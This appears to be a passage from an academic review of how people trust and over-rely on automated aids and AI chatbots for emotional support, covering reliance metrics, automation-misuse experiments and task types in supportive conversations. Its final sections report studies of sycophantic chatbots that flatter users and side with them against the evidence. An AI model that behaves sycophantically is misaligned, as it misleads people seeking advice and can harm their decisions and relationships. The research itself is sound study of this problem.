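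Habit also makes behaviour harder to predict from intention. According to Sheeran and Webb, some experience with a behaviour makes intentions more stable, and so better predictors, but with a great deal of experience the behaviour becomes automatic and intention predicts it less well. Someone who talks to a chatbot in bed every night may no longer be deciding to do so. Intention may therefore be the weakest predictor for heavy users, who see the most answers and so have the most chances to follow a bad one.

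### The Automation Acceptance Model

In the Technology Acceptance Model, people's beliefs about a technology shape their intention to use it, and that intention leads to use. Mahtab Ghazizadeh, John Lee and Linda Boyle extended the model in *Extending the Technology Acceptance Model to Assess Automation* (2012). Their Automation Acceptance Model keeps perceived usefulness and ease of use, and adds trust and compatibility, which is how well the system fits the task and the person doing it. It also adds feedback, in which people's experience of using a system changes the beliefs that led them to use it.

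Suppose two people with insomnia give the same answers to an acceptance survey and start using the same chatbot. In the first week, one gets sound advice. The other gets a suggestion to nap for two hours every afternoon, follows it and sleeps worse. The original model predicts the same use for both, based on their survey answers alone. The extended model predicts that their trust will diverge, and then their use, so the tool's actual reliability can influence acceptance through users' experiences with it.

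Feedback also makes early experiences important. Someone who abandons a chatbot after one bad answer gets no further evidence about it, so her low opinion may last even if the company fixes the fault. Someone who has a better first week keeps using it and can revise her opinion later. Because the model includes compatibility, it can also account for the same person accepting a chatbot for planning a difficult conversation but rejecting it for managing panic attacks.

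Feedback corrects people's trust only if they can recognise a failure. They may recognise bad advice about naps within days, but bad advice about whether to confront a parent may take years to recognise, and they may blame the parent instead. The model's outcome is still use of the system, so it can help predict whether the second person with insomnia goes back to the chatbot, but it has no variable for whether she follows the next bad answer.

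### Calibration, resolution and specificity of trust

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it, because circumstances also affect it. For example, an operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people sometimes have to rely on a system they don't much trust. A person in distress at night with nobody to call may be in that position.

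Lee and See describe three ways in which trust can match or fail to match what a system can do:

- **Calibration** is the match between a person's trust and the system's capability. If a chatbot gives good advice 80% of the time and a user expects about that, her trust is well calibrated. If she expects 95%, she overtrusts it.
- **Resolution** is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Someone who gives 6 out of 10 to a chatbot that is right half the time, and 6.5 to one that is right 95% of the time, has poor resolution.
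- **Specificity** is how closely trust follows particular functions and moments. With high functional specificity, a user might trust a chatbot's breathing exercises but not its claims about drug interactions. With high temporal specificity, she would trust it less late in a long conversation if its answers had started to deteriorate.

Questionnaires usually ask about a chatbot as a whole. Even if the researcher knew how reliable the chatbot was, the answers could at best show whether the respondent's general trust was well calibrated, which isn't enough to rule out overreliance. A user who correctly believes that 80% of a chatbot's advice is good, but cannot tell which 80%, may reasonably decide to follow all of it, including the bad advice.

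### Measuring overreliance answer by answer

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, define overreliance as a behaviour and describe it as typically unintentional. A question about someone's plans is a poor way to detect something that they do not plan. A direct measure requires a set of answers whose quality the researcher knows and a record of which ones the person followed:

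Overreliance = bad answers followed / all bad answers

Underreliance = good answers not followed / all good answers

Discrimination = (good answers followed / all good answers) − (bad answers followed / all bad answers)

Discrimination also equals 1 minus the sum of the other two. It is 1 for someone who follows every good answer and no bad ones, and 0 for someone who is equally likely to follow good and bad answers.

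A hypothetical chatbot gives 100 pieces of advice, 80 of them good. User A follows 90% of the good advice and 90% of the bad. User B follows 90% of the good advice but only 20% of the bad. User C is more cautious than A but no better at telling good advice from bad, and follows about 75% of each.

| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice followed (of 80) | 72 | 72 | 61 |
| Bad advice followed (of 20) | 18 | 4 | 15 |
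| Total followed | 90 | 76 | 76 |
| Overreliance | .90 | .20 | .75 |
| Underreliance | .10 | .10 | .24 |
| Discrimination | .00 | .70 | .01 |

Users A and B could easily give the same answers to an acceptance survey, even though A's overreliance is .9 and B's is .2. Both get a lot of good advice from the chatbot, so both have good reason to call it useful and to intend to keep using it.

Knowing how much advice each person followed would not solve the problem either, because B and C each follow 76 pieces but C acts on nearly four times as much bad advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also separates how likely a person is to follow a recommendation from how well they distinguish between situations. Following advice too readily and distinguishing poorly between situations call for different remedies. A general warning to trust the chatbot less might make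 A behave like C, who follows 3 fewer bad pieces of advice and 11 fewer good ones. To become like B, A would need to get better at recognising bad advice.

A's overreliance matters more when bad advice can do more harm. If each good piece of advice she follows brings one unit of benefit and each bad piece does c units of harm, she gains overall when 72 is greater than 18c. Bad advice must therefore do less than four times as much harm as good advice does good. For B, the limit is 18 times. Suggestions to go for a walk probably fall well within A's limit, but a suggestion to stop taking an antidepressant abruptly might not.

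Frequent use increases the number of bad answers a person follows without changing the share of bad answers they follow. If B asks for ten times as much advice, she will get 200 bad pieces and follow 40 of them. If A asks for only 20 pieces, she will get 4 bad ones and follow three or four. B is much better at rejecting bad advice, but she acts on more of it because she uses the chatbot so much. Counting her chatbot sessions would therefore be a poor way to assess her judgment, though it would give a reasonable idea of her exposure. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise distinguish overreliance in a single instance from overdependence, a lasting pattern of using AI in place of one's own judgment, and note that each can occur without the other.

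### What the person would have done anyway

Like the misuse score in the experiment with camouflaged soldiers, the formula for overreliance counts mistakes that the person would have made anyway. Many experiments deal with this by asking participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the cases in which one answer is right and the other wrong into four outcomes. When the person is right and the AI is wrong, they can keep their answer (correct self-reliance) or switch (overreliance). When the person is wrong and the AI is right, they can switch (correct AI reliance) or keep their answer (incorrect self-reliance). *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two ratios based on these outcomes:

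Relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

Relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + overreliance)

Both would be 1 for someone who always switched to the AI's answer when the AI was right and they were wrong, and never switched when the AI was wrong and they were right.

Suppose that A had already planned to do what the chatbot suggested in 15 of the 20 bad cases. In the other five she had a better plan, and she abandoned it three times. She still acts on bad advice 18 times, so the simple formula still gives .9, although the chatbot changed her plans for the worse only three times. Her relative self-reliance is 2/5, or .4, because she kept her better plan in two of the five cases.

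This method is fairer to the chatbot, but it ignores cases in which the user and the chatbot agreed from the start. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) also measures reliance only where the user's first answer differs from the AI's. That is sensible for image classification, where a matching answer gives no sign of influence, but it is a serious omission for chatbots that tend to agree with their users. If a woman is half inclined to send her sister an angry message, and sends it after a chatbot approves, she would not count as having over-relied. Yet she might have waited until morning without that approval. To capture this, a researcher would have to record how sure she was beforehand, as well as what she planned to do.

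Raees and Papangelis screened 729 search results and found only 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively. In 20 of them, at least some participants were novices. Twenty also collected subjective measures, so most researchers in this area still ask people for their opinions, but not as a substitute for measuring behaviour. Raees and Papangelis say recent evidence suggests that trust ratings don't indicate whether people rely on AI appropriately.

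### Comparing people and comparing occasions

A more general problem also prevents acceptance surveys from measuring overreliance. In a typical survey, each person gives a single score for usefulness, for trust and for intention, and the coefficients describe how people with high scores differ from people with low scores. Measuring overreliance requires data on how the same person responds to different answers from the tool, which these scores don't provide.

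A pattern across people can be the opposite of the pattern within each person. Fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow typists because they have had more practice. But any one typist makes more mistakes when she speeds up. Someone who knew only the comparison between typists might wrongly conclude that she would make fewer mistakes by typing faster.

The people who trust a chatbot most may not be the ones who follow its worst advice. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do, though one surprising result is not enough to establish this.

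People's reasons for following advice also change from one occasion to the next. Ibrahim and colleagues summarise earlier models in which reliance depends on how likely people think the AI is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. A woman may be confident in her own view of her marriage but unsure whether her sleeping pills are safe with alcohol. She could reject a chatbot's advice about her marriage and accept its advice about the pills without changing her overall rating of its usefulness.

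Researchers could test whether survey answers predict overreliance by giving people an acceptance questionnaire, then showing them advice of known quality and recording whether they follow it. The concern that perceived usefulness encourages overreliance would gain support if people who rated a chatbot as useful but unreliable had lower discrimination scores than everyone else, meaning they were worse at following good advice and rejecting bad advice. Higher rates of following bad advice would not be enough evidence, because enthusiastic users might follow more advice of every kind.

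## Accepting or rejecting automation on attitude: what the experiments found

According to the third step of the argument, people who rely on a tool for reasons other than its accuracy will follow it when it is wrong. Human-factors researchers have tested this with aids whose every answer they could score, such as target detectors and automatic plant controllers. Participants often disregarded accuracy, but many did so by refusing help from an aid that had outperformed them.

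### Appraisal errors and intent errors

Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce, in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, trace bad decisions about automation to three mistakes. A person may not notice that she can choose between using the machine and doing the job herself (a recognition error). She may misjudge how well she or the machine performs (an appraisal error). Or she may know which is likely to give the better result and still choose the other (an action error, which the same group later called an intent error).

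A driver who ignores his navigation system because he wrongly thinks its traffic data are a day old makes an appraisal error, which better information would correct. If he knows that its routes are faster than his own but ignores them because he enjoys finding his way, he makes an intent error, and telling him again how good the system is will not help. A person who follows a chatbot's advice despite correctly believing that her own judgment is better also makes an intent error, in this case misuse.

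In an earlier framework, Dzindolet and colleagues attribute these decisions to cognitive, social and motivational processes. The cognitive process is automation bias, in which people use the machine's answer as a shortcut instead of looking for evidence themselves. In one study they cite, many pilots whose computer proposed a poor flight plan explored fewer alternatives than pilots who received no proposal.

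In the main social process, a person compares how reliable she thinks the aid is with how reliable she thinks she is. The framework calls the result "perceived utility". This differs from the perceived usefulness measured in acceptance surveys, which ask about one tool and rarely about the alternative. Both estimates can be wrong, because people tend to overestimate their own ability and, before they have used an aid, to expect it to perform almost perfectly. Wanting control and feeling that one ought to do one's own work can also affect the choice.

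The motivational process concerns effort. People tend to leave more to a machine when they are tired, bored or busy, or when their own contribution seems unnecessary. High stakes should make them work harder and rely on it less. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that misuse might not occur in combat, and mention Gulf War soldiers who told interviewers they had turned off their automated systems. But the framework is unclear about how stakes affect disuse. It predicts that large rewards will sometimes lead people to reject a good aid, but also that larger rewards would have reduced disuse in the group's own experiments, which did not vary the size of the reward.

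### Students who bet on themselves

To separate intent errors from appraisal errors, a researcher has to show people how well they and the aid have performed before asking them to choose between the two. Dzindolet and colleagues did this with a version of the camouflaged-soldier task in which students saw the automated detector's result for each picture only after they had made their own decision and rated their confidence.

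At the end, some students learned how many errors they and the detector had made. The researchers then offered every student 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials, and had them choose whether to be paid for their own decisions or the detector's. Even among those who had learned that the detector was far more accurate, 81% chose their own.

The mistake cost students little money. A student who made 60 errors in 200 pictures, when the detector made 30, could expect $3.50 from her own decisions and $4.25 from the detector's. She might reasonably give up 75 cents for the satisfaction of earning the coupons herself, but her choice would still count as disuse.

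The students' written explanations suggest several motives. In one of the experiments, 23% of participants said they trusted the detector less than themselves. Those whose feedback had shown that the detector was more accurate were making an appraisal error that the feedback had failed to correct. Others felt morally obliged to rely on their own work, and one wrote that payment for her own performance seemed "more 'fair'". This reason was much more common among students whose aid was supposedly another student (44%) than among those whose aid was automated (17%), presumably because taking credit for a classmate's work feels more like cheating. The 81% therefore probably includes both kinds of error, in unknown proportions.

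Another group had learned that they and the detector made about the same number of errors. Of these students, 71% justified choosing themselves by saying they would not earn more by switching. They were right, so their choice was not disuse. But it shows a preference, since people with no reason to favour either option might have split more evenly. Dzindolet and colleagues think relying on oneself gives an illusion of control.

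Students showed none of this reluctance in their expectations beforehand. They predicted that an automated aid would make an average of 14 errors in the next 200 pictures, and a human aid 46. An acceptance survey at that point would have recorded a strong preference for the automated aid. Yet Lee and See cite later work by the same group in which people rejected automated aids more often than human ones, despite saying they preferred automated aids.

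### Trust weighed against self-confidence

Someone who thinks highly of an aid may still not use it if they think more highly of their own ability. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four experiments that examined this balance with a simulated pasteurization plant. Operators repeatedly rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in running the plant by hand, and Lee tracked how much they used each controller.

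One operator might rate her trust in the automation at 7 out of 10 and her self-confidence at 9, while another rates hers at 4 and 2. If use depends on the difference between trust and self-confidence, the second operator will use the automation more, although researchers who measured only trust would predict the opposite.

Trust, self-confidence and a personal bias for each operator together accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in use of the three controllers. These figures overstate how responsive the operators were. The model was autoregressive, so it predicted each value partly from earlier ones, and the operators seldom changed their settings. Their habits and personal biases could therefore account for much of the explained variance.

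The personal biases are evidence that operators chose based on attitude. Some operators favoured manual control and others favoured automation, even after the model accounted for trust and self-confidence. In the third experiment, Lee found that these biases matched the operators' general attitudes to automation. Because the biases ran in both directions, a population of such operators would produce some misuse and some disuse of the same machine.

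People who compare an aid with themselves can also seem indifferent to its accuracy when they aren't. Dzindolet and colleagues expect a more reliable aid to attract more use only when people come to see it as better than they are. If a woman believes that she is right 85% of the time, she has a reason to work alone whether the aid is right 60% or 80% of the time. In an experiment comparing those two aids, reliability would have no effect on her choice. She would switch only to an aid that seemed to be right more than 85% of the time. If her true accuracy is 65%, the 80% aid she rejects is more accurate than she is.

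### When people see the aid's answer first

The same group reported misuse rather than disuse in the version of the experiment where participants saw the detector's verdict before deciding. Participants erred on 27% of the pictures the detector got wrong and 13% of those it got right, and the pattern held at all three levels of detector accuracy. Dzindolet and colleagues take the higher error rate on pictures the detector got wrong as a sign of overreliance, and the contrast with the coupon experiments as indirect evidence for automation bias.

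Anyone who gives the detector any weight will make more errors when it is wrong than when it is right, so that difference does not show overreliance.

Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such decisions, can be used to work out when a participant should overrule the detector. Suppose a participant working alone is right on 80% of pictures and her mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. If the detector is right 90% of the time, the odds in favour of its verdict are nine to one, so she should overrule it only when her own impression favours the other answer by more than that. If it is right 60% of the time, the threshold falls to 1.5 to one.

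The theory treats her impressions of pictures with and without a soldier as two bell curves, with centres d′ standard deviations apart. An accuracy of 80% corresponds to a d′ of about 1.68. If k is the odds in favour of the detector's verdict and Φ is the area under the standard bell curve up to a given point, then for the best possible user:

Error rate when the detector is wrong = 1 − Φ(d′/2 − ln k / d′)

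Error rate when the detector is right = 1 − Φ(d′/2 + ln k / d′)

The table compares the results with what participants would score overall if the reported 27% and 13% applied to each detector.

| Detector's accuracy | Best user's errors when detector is wrong | Best user's errors when detector is right | Best user's errors overall | Participants' errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 27% | 14% | 19% | 19% |
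| 75% | 43% | 7% | 16% | 17% |
| 90% | 68% | 2% | 8% | 14% |

Participants used the 60% detector almost as well as possible. With the 90% detector, they made far more errors than necessary because they overruled it too often. Accepting all its verdicts would have lowered their error rate to 10%. The best user accepts about two-thirds of the 90% detector's wrong verdicts, which looks like gross misuse if one counts only those cases.

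These calculations are rough. The 80% is an assumption. The 27% and 13% are averages over the three groups, and the researchers estimated them partly from confidence ratings, so they are not exact shares of pictures. Still, comparing what participants did with copying the 90% detector doesn't depend on the assumed 80%.

*Leaving money on the table* (2025), a newer experiment, found the same kind of shortfall by comparing performance directly with an optimal strategy. Its 127 participants did a signal detection task with and without a diagnostic aid, and the researchers varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty between participants. Performance with the aid was always below the optimum, and the gap was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. People did not increase their dependence enough when the aid improved or when they needed it more.

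It is therefore still uncertain whether the timing of an aid's answer changes the direction of error. The two sets of camouflage experiments also measured different things, since participants in one judged a series of pictures with the detector's help, while those in the other made a single bet on whose record to use. The pilots who explored fewer alternatives after seeing a poor plan are better evidence that an early answer can lead people to search less themselves.

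### Failing to check an automated system

The strongest evidence for misuse comes from tasks where people have to notice that a machine has failed. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), 24 adults ran a flight simulation with three simultaneous tasks. They kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks by hand. A computer monitored four gauges and corrected the faults it detected, while participants had to catch those it missed. The researchers warned them that the computer was not completely reliable, but told them to focus on the two manual tasks.

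Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For some participants, the computer detected 14 of them (87.5%) in every block, and for others it always detected nine (56.25%). For the rest, it alternated between these two rates from block to block.

In the first block, participants whose computer had constant reliability and those whose computer alternated between high and low reliability caught similar shares of the faults that the computer missed. From the second block on, the alternating-reliability group caught significantly more, and after the fourth block they caught over 80%, while the constant-reliability group's share stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the computer's fault detection, and the constant-reliability group improved but still caught a smaller share than the other group.

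When the computer's reliability was constant, people missed failures at similar rates whether it detected 87.5% or 56.25% of the faults, with no significant difference between the two. That is close to what the third step predicts. The worse computer left seven faults per block to the human instead of two, so the same rate of inattention would let three and a half times as many faults through. But with 24 people divided among these conditions, each constant group probably had only about six, and a comparison that small could easily miss a real difference.

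Workload also mattered. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people in total. When watching the gauges was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whatever the computer's reliability. So participants with three tasks were short of attention and gave less of it to a system that seemed to behave consistently, rather than simply being convinced that the computer was right.

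The design also hid the consequences of missed faults. When both the computer and the participant missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on and the gauge corrected itself after ten seconds, so an inattentive participant saw a machine that appeared to be working. Failures can also stay hidden outside the laboratory. Lee and See describe how the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours, without the crew intervening, before it ran aground.

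Failing to notice a fault in automation is misuse but not an intent error, because the person has not decided to accept the fault. The failure could still start with an attitude. In Lee's fourth pasteurization experiment, operators checked automation more often when they distrusted it, so someone who trusts a machine from the start will tend to collect less evidence about its failures. Low trust can reduce misuse by prompting extra checks, even if it never leads the person to switch the machine off.

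### Liking and attitudes that people cannot report

Lee and See argue that trust is ultimately a feeling, and that feelings influence people's reasoning about a machine more than the reverse. On this view, whether people choose automation depends partly on whether they like it, not only on how its accuracy compares with their own. Lee and See cite experiments in which people more readily accepted software with a personality similar to their own. Dominant people preferred a program that told them "You should definitely do this", and submissive people preferred "Perhaps you should do this", though the phrasing has no bearing on whether the recommendation is correct.

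An implicit attitude is a quick, automatic association, for example between machines and something good or bad, that a person may not notice or be able to describe. In *Effects of implicit attitudes toward automation on trust in an automated system*, Merritt, Heimbaugh and colleagues (2013) studied how these attitudes affect trust. They concluded that users may not be able to report accurately why they trust a system as much as they do, and that researchers may need implicit measures as well as questionnaires to explain trust.

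An acceptance survey could overstate how much perceived usefulness affects willingness to use a tool, because people who already like the tool for reasons they cannot identify may explain their willingness by calling it useful.

Liking an automated adviser also does not necessarily lead people to over-rely on it. *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, by Merritt, Sinha and colleagues, builds on earlier evidence that trust and liking both matter for reliance on a single automated adviser. In their experiment, participants screened X-ray images while receiving advice from both an automated aid and what they believed was another person. Participants relied far too little on both advisers and left much good advice unused, though their attitudes may have influenced which adviser they preferred.

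Feelings can sometimes be a good guide to performance. Lee and See describe a gambling experiment in which healthy participants began to avoid bad bets before they could say which bets were risky. Their skin conductance, a physical sign of emotion, rose before they made risky choices. Patients with damage to a part of the brain involved in emotion did much worse, although their reasoning was intact. A vague dislike of a machine may therefore be prejudice, or it may accurately reflect several failures that the person can no longer list. However, the gamblers saw their losses after each bet, while the participants watching the gauges had no such feedback.

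### When reliance follows reliability

Several experiments have found that people do respond to an aid's accuracy. Dzindolet and colleagues cite two studies, one by Victor Riley and one by Neville Moray and co-workers, in which people relied more on a more reliable system. They also report that students were less likely to reject the superior camouflage detector when they received feedback on its performance after each picture, at the end of the series, or both. Feedback did not eliminate these rejections, however, as the 81% figure shows.

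The flight simulation suggests that people notice an aid's reliability more easily when it changes. Participants whose computer alternated between good and poor performance stayed alert to its failures, while those with a constantly poor computer did not. People may learn more from seeing an aid get worse than from seeing a steady error rate. They also need enough spare attention to see the errors. Participants who had only the gauges to watch had enough.

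How obvious the errors are also matters. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of automated alerts, reviews evidence that people depend less on an aid as its reliability falls. But once accuracy drops below about 75%, they may keep depending on it even when they would do better to ignore it. Together with the newer finding that people underuse the most reliable aids, this suggests that people adjust their reliance in the right direction but not far enough, so they rely too much on bad aids and too little on good ones.

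People can also lose too much trust in automation after seeing it make errors. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three more studies with the camouflage task. Students at first considered the detector trustworthy and reliable, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable detectors. High expectations may be part of the reason. If students expect about 14 errors in 200 pictures, as in the earlier experiment, a detector that is right 90% of the time will disappoint them, because it makes 20.

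The same studies found that explaining why the detector might err prevented this loss of trust, but it also led students to trust and rely on the detector more even when that trust was unwarranted. An explanation can make an error seem understandable without making the next one easier to recognise. Reputation can have a similar effect. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people responded more slowly to alarms after false ones, but not if they had heard gossip that false alarms were rarer than they really were.

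Trust may depend on performance from quite early on. In a pasteurization study, Muir and Moray found that operators' trust began with faith in the machine and only later rested on how dependable and predictable it was. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated the procedure with undergraduates in *Revisiting human-machine trust* and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. This makes it less likely that people generally trust a machine before seeing evidence of its performance, although the students' high expectations of the camouflage detector show that they came with assumptions.

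These experiments support part of the third step, in that people use or reject automation for reasons other than its accuracy, including pride, habit, a sense of fairness and general attitudes to machines. But those reasons lead to disuse at least as readily as to misuse. In the clearest intent errors, people rejected an aid after seeing that it performed better than they did. Misuse was clearest among people who were too busy to check a machine or could not see that it had failed. A survey of how much they valued reliability would probably not have identified them.

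The harm from ignoring accuracy therefore depends on the person's habit and the quality of the aid. Someone who is right 80% of the time and always relies on her own judgment does 20 points better than an aid that is right 60% of the time, but ten points worse than one that is right 90% of the time. If she always follows the aid instead, she loses 20 points with the first and gains ten with the second. She ignores accuracy in both cases, so researchers could not tell which habit she had from the low weight she gave reliability in a survey.

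## What reliability means when the task is emotional support

The fourth step of the argument equates overreliance in emotional support with following a wrong answer. That only makes sense if replies are right or wrong and somebody can tell which, as the researchers could with the photographs of camouflaged soldiers. Some of what a chatbot says in a supportive conversation can be judged right or wrong, but for the rest it is unclear what would count as a right answer.

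### Four tasks in one conversation

Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot at midnight because her boyfriend hasn't answered her messages since lunch. She has taken a sleeping pill after two glasses of wine and asks whether that is dangerous. She asks whether she should break up with him, and whether his silence means he is losing interest. She would also rather not be alone with all this. These are four different tasks, and what counts as a wrong reply is different for each.

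| Task | Can a reply be wrong? | Who could tell? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual information and crisis response | Yes | A pharmacist or clinician, but seldom the user | At once |
| Personal advice | Yes, if another course would have turned out better | The user, in part | After weeks or years, and rarely for certain |
| Interpretation of the situation | Yes, though the chatbot hears only one side | Someone who knows both sides | When more facts come out, if they do |
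| Comfort and company | Yes, if it fails to comfort or does harm later | The user for the comfort, perhaps a clinician for the harm | The same night for the comfort, much later for the harm |

Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, divide emotional support differently, by whether the psychological need behind it is companionship, coping guidance, or reflection on questions of meaning. This suits a study of why people turn to chatbots but is less helpful for judging reliability. A question about medication and a question about living with a difficult sister could both count as coping guidance, but a stranger could look up only the answer about medication.

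The question about the pill is the closest match to the soldier photographs. Combining alcohol and sleeping pills is dangerous whatever the woman believes, and a pharmacist could quickly check whether the chatbot's reply is correct. If the chatbot tells her not to worry and she pours another glass, she has over-relied on it in the ordinary sense.

Crisis response is nearly as easy to judge, but more than one reply can be acceptable, and timing matters because the same suggestion to find a therapist can be right at one point and wrong at another. Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, worked out rules for this with three mental-health professionals. Under their rules, advice is premature if it urges long-term plans on someone who still needs immediate help, and it lags if it offers only calming exercises to someone who is ready to plan.

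Good personal advice can still end badly, as when someone takes a sensible new job and the employer goes bankrupt, so a single outcome is weak evidence of the advice's quality. Researchers usually rely on the judgment of a group of people instead, which is reasonable as long as nobody treats that judgment as the truth.

When a user asks a chatbot to interpret someone's behaviour, there is often a correct answer that the chatbot can't know. The boyfriend's silence has a cause, but it isn't in the woman's message. The best reply may be that nobody could tell from what she has written, so a confident verdict is a mistake even if it happens to be true. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) describes a Reddit user who told ChatGPT about a conflict with a colleague. ChatGPT agreed that the colleague had been disrespectful and praised the user's bravery. The user later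 decided that they had read too much into the colleague's behaviour, and that acting on the reply would have escalated an imaginary dispute. This later interpretation is also unconfirmed, because nobody asked the colleague.

The fourth step therefore holds for facts and, with some allowance for timing, for crises. It also holds in principle for advice and interpretation, though most of those replies will never be scored. Reliability in offering comfort needs a different explanation.

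### The case for judging comfort by its usefulness

When a person turns to a chatbot for comfort, feeling helped is part of what she wants. If it calms her on nine bad nights out of ten, it is 90% reliable at calming her, and she can count those nights better than any expert. Perceived usefulness and perceived reliability are then nearly the same belief. They can differ more when she asks about drugs, because she may find a false statement very useful until it harms her. A survey respondent who is thinking of emotional support is therefore answering sensibly if she cares more about whether the chatbot helps than whether it is correct. That may be why emotional support was by far the best predictor of intention among the adults Park and colleagues surveyed.

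People also seem able to distinguish being comforted from being informed. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 391 US adults discuss a personal situation with one of two chatbots. Both ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, but one affirmed the user's views and the other stayed impartial. Participants rated the affirming chatbot higher for understanding and care (by 0.54 standard deviations) and for validation (by 0.73), but rated the two about equally for practical information. If feeling good had raised every rating, participants should have rated the affirming chatbot higher for information too.

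This argument is limited because comfort often depends on a claim. "You did nothing wrong" soothes the woman only if she believes it, and that interpretation may be false. A person could avoid this risk by sitting with her in silence, but a chatbot can offer only words. The woman can tell whether she feels better, but she could also be wrong about whether the chatbot caused the improvement.

### When relief and later benefit diverge

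A man with health anxiety gets a headache and asks a chatbot whether it could be a brain tumour. The chatbot says, correctly, that this is very unlikely. His worry drops from 8 out of 10 to 3. An hour later he wonders whether he described the headache properly, so he asks again and gets the same relief. Asking has now relieved his worry twice, and he has had no chance to find out that it would have faded on its own.

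Clinicians use the term "reassurance-seeking" for asking the same question repeatedly to relieve a worry. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites a paper by Golden and Aboujaoude, which argues that general-purpose chatbots may reinforce this habit in people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder. A friend eventually tires of the question, but a chatbot will keep answering it at any hour. The argument is plausible, but it rests on theory about these conditions and doesn't establish how often chatbots have this effect.

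Suppose the man asks twice a day in the first week and ten times a day two months later. Each answer still takes 5 points off his worry. His daily relief from the chatbot has risen from 10 points to 50 because he has more worry to relieve. If he filled in an acceptance survey then, he would probably rate the chatbot as more useful than before. He would also be right to call it reliable, since every answer was true.

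The formula for overreliance does not work here, because there were no bad answers to follow. If he is relying on the chatbot too much, the problem is in his pattern of asking, which cannot be detected by checking individual replies. The fourth step is therefore incomplete even where answers can be scored, because a person can rely too much on a tool that never makes a mistake.

Outside anxiety disorders, the best evidence on relief and later benefit comes from a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues with 1,364 US adults. Those assigned to a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The chatbot was affirming, impartial or challenging. People with the affirming chatbot felt better after their conversations and found them more helpful than people with the impartial or challenging one did. They also felt more understood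 by it over time, although it had no memory of earlier conversations.

The good feeling was mostly limited to the conversations. Compared with the impartial chatbot, the affirming one did not make people feel more understood by other humans or more open to being wrong, and it did not improve their emotional well-being more. Their satisfaction with real social interactions was lower, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, but the difference was small and the researchers had preregistered the measure as exploratory. These results are better evidence that the relief brought no further benefit than that it did lasting harm.

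The researchers also built the topics around actions that might be unwise, so a chatbot's agreement could easily do harm. Agreement poses less risk to someone grieving for a parent.

### Why users learn little from experience

In the camouflage experiments, feedback made students less likely to reject the better detector. People who use chatbots for support seldom get that kind of feedback.

The effects of advice usually appear long after the conversation and are hard to separate from everything else that happened. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, using software that kept the text private. Some users had sent personal messages that Claude drafted, then returned to express regret, including "it wasn't me". Those users noticed that something had gone wrong, but someone whose message slightly weakens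 a friendship may never connect the two.

Users also can't know how they would have felt if they hadn't opened the app. People tend to message a chatbot when they feel their worst, and moods usually improve from there. If seven in ten bad nights lead to a better morning anyway, a chatbot that has no effect will seem to work seven times in ten. To find out whether it helps, a user would have to leave the app closed on some bad nights and compare, and few people do this.

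Sycophancy makes the feedback actively misleading. A sycophantic model agrees with users or flatters them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Like the green "OK" light that stayed on after missed faults in the flight simulation, its replies can reassure users when something is wrong, and they can feel better as they get worse.

### Experiments on sycophantic advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 language models endorse users' actions. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided in every case that the writer had behaved badly, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

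The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 US participants. In two of them, people imagined being the writer in one of these disputes and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or sided with the forum. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own past for eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. The table gives the effect of the sycophantic version, in points on seven-point scales.

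| | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801) | Live chat about a real conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

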